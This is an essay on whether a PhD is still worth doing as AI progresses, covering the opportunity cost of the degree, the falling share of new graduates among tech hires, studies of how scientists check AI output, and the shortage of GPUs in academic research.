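The best argument against doing a PhD starts from forecasts of AI progress. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, a researcher at Anthropic, argued in a widely shared post that people who believe AI will soon match humans at most intellectual work should choose projects that produce results before AI makes them obsolete. A PhD looks like the opposite, because it takes years and its benefits come late. Suppose a graduate could earn $150,000 a year at a company or get $45,000 a year in stipend and benefits as a student. Five years of study would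 cost about $525,000 in lost pay, ignoring tax and interest. To break even, the degree would have to raise the graduate's pay by about $26,000 a year for 20 years, or by $105,000 a year if AI ended that advantage after five years.

The calculation depends almost entirely on how long expertise will keep its value, which nobody knows. Isola replies that forecasts can be wrong by a factor of ten. He himself cites Sohl-Dickstein's post to support working on things that help people now, such as cancer diagnosis, even if AI may cure the disease later. That answers the objection to long projects better than the objection to long degrees, although a PhD usually consists of several projects lasting about a year each, and a student who changes their mind can leave after the second.

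A company job is also not always available as an alternative. A student with an offer from a frontier lab has a hard decision, but most applicants have no such offer. New graduates made up only 7 percent of hires at large technology companies in 2024, less than half their share in 2019, according to figures from the investment firm SignalFire cited by 爱范儿.

Another objection concerns the purpose of the degree. Richardson (2026), in *The human struggle can no longer be the point of research*, argues that universities restrict the use of AI to protect themselves while claiming to defend intellectual craft. If only the result matters, a student has little reason to work for a year on something an AI could do in a week. The obvious reply is that a thesis produces both findings and a person who can judge findings, and AI has made only the findings easier to produce.

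Evidence on how scientists use AI gives that reply some support. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed more than half a million scientific messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. The scientists asked it to clarify, check or revise its output after about a third of their requests, and did so more often when the task needed more expertise. Campus Technology's *AI's Productivity Gains in Science Tempered by Time Spent Validating Outputs* (2026) reports a study involving Google, DeepMind and MIT in which scientists saved a lot of time with AI but lost some of it checking the results.

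Three OpenAI employees wrote the ChatGPT study, and its sample contains only people who had signed up for the company's plan for academic researchers. A follow-up message doesn't prove that the scientist caught an error. More importantly, both studies describe people who are already trained, so they suggest that today's experts are useful but not that the world will need as many new ones in 2032.

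The Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan is more optimistic. In a talk that The Information covered, he argued that AI lacks the creativity for major breakthroughs in AI research, so researchers will spend more of their time on ideas and less on running experiments. AI has since solved famous open problems in mathematics, which makes it hard to argue that it lacks such creativity in general, but he could still be right about how researchers will spend their time.

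It would also change what universities are short of. Academics told CSET in 2022 that they needed people more than GPUs. Chandar and Frazier cite an OpenAI figure that AI agents there do the equivalent of 3.1 days of work for each day of human labour, using models that are months ahead of the public ones. A student whose agents can write and launch three days' worth of experiments every day has much less need for an assistant but needs more GPUs to run those experiments, and the typical academic still has about four.
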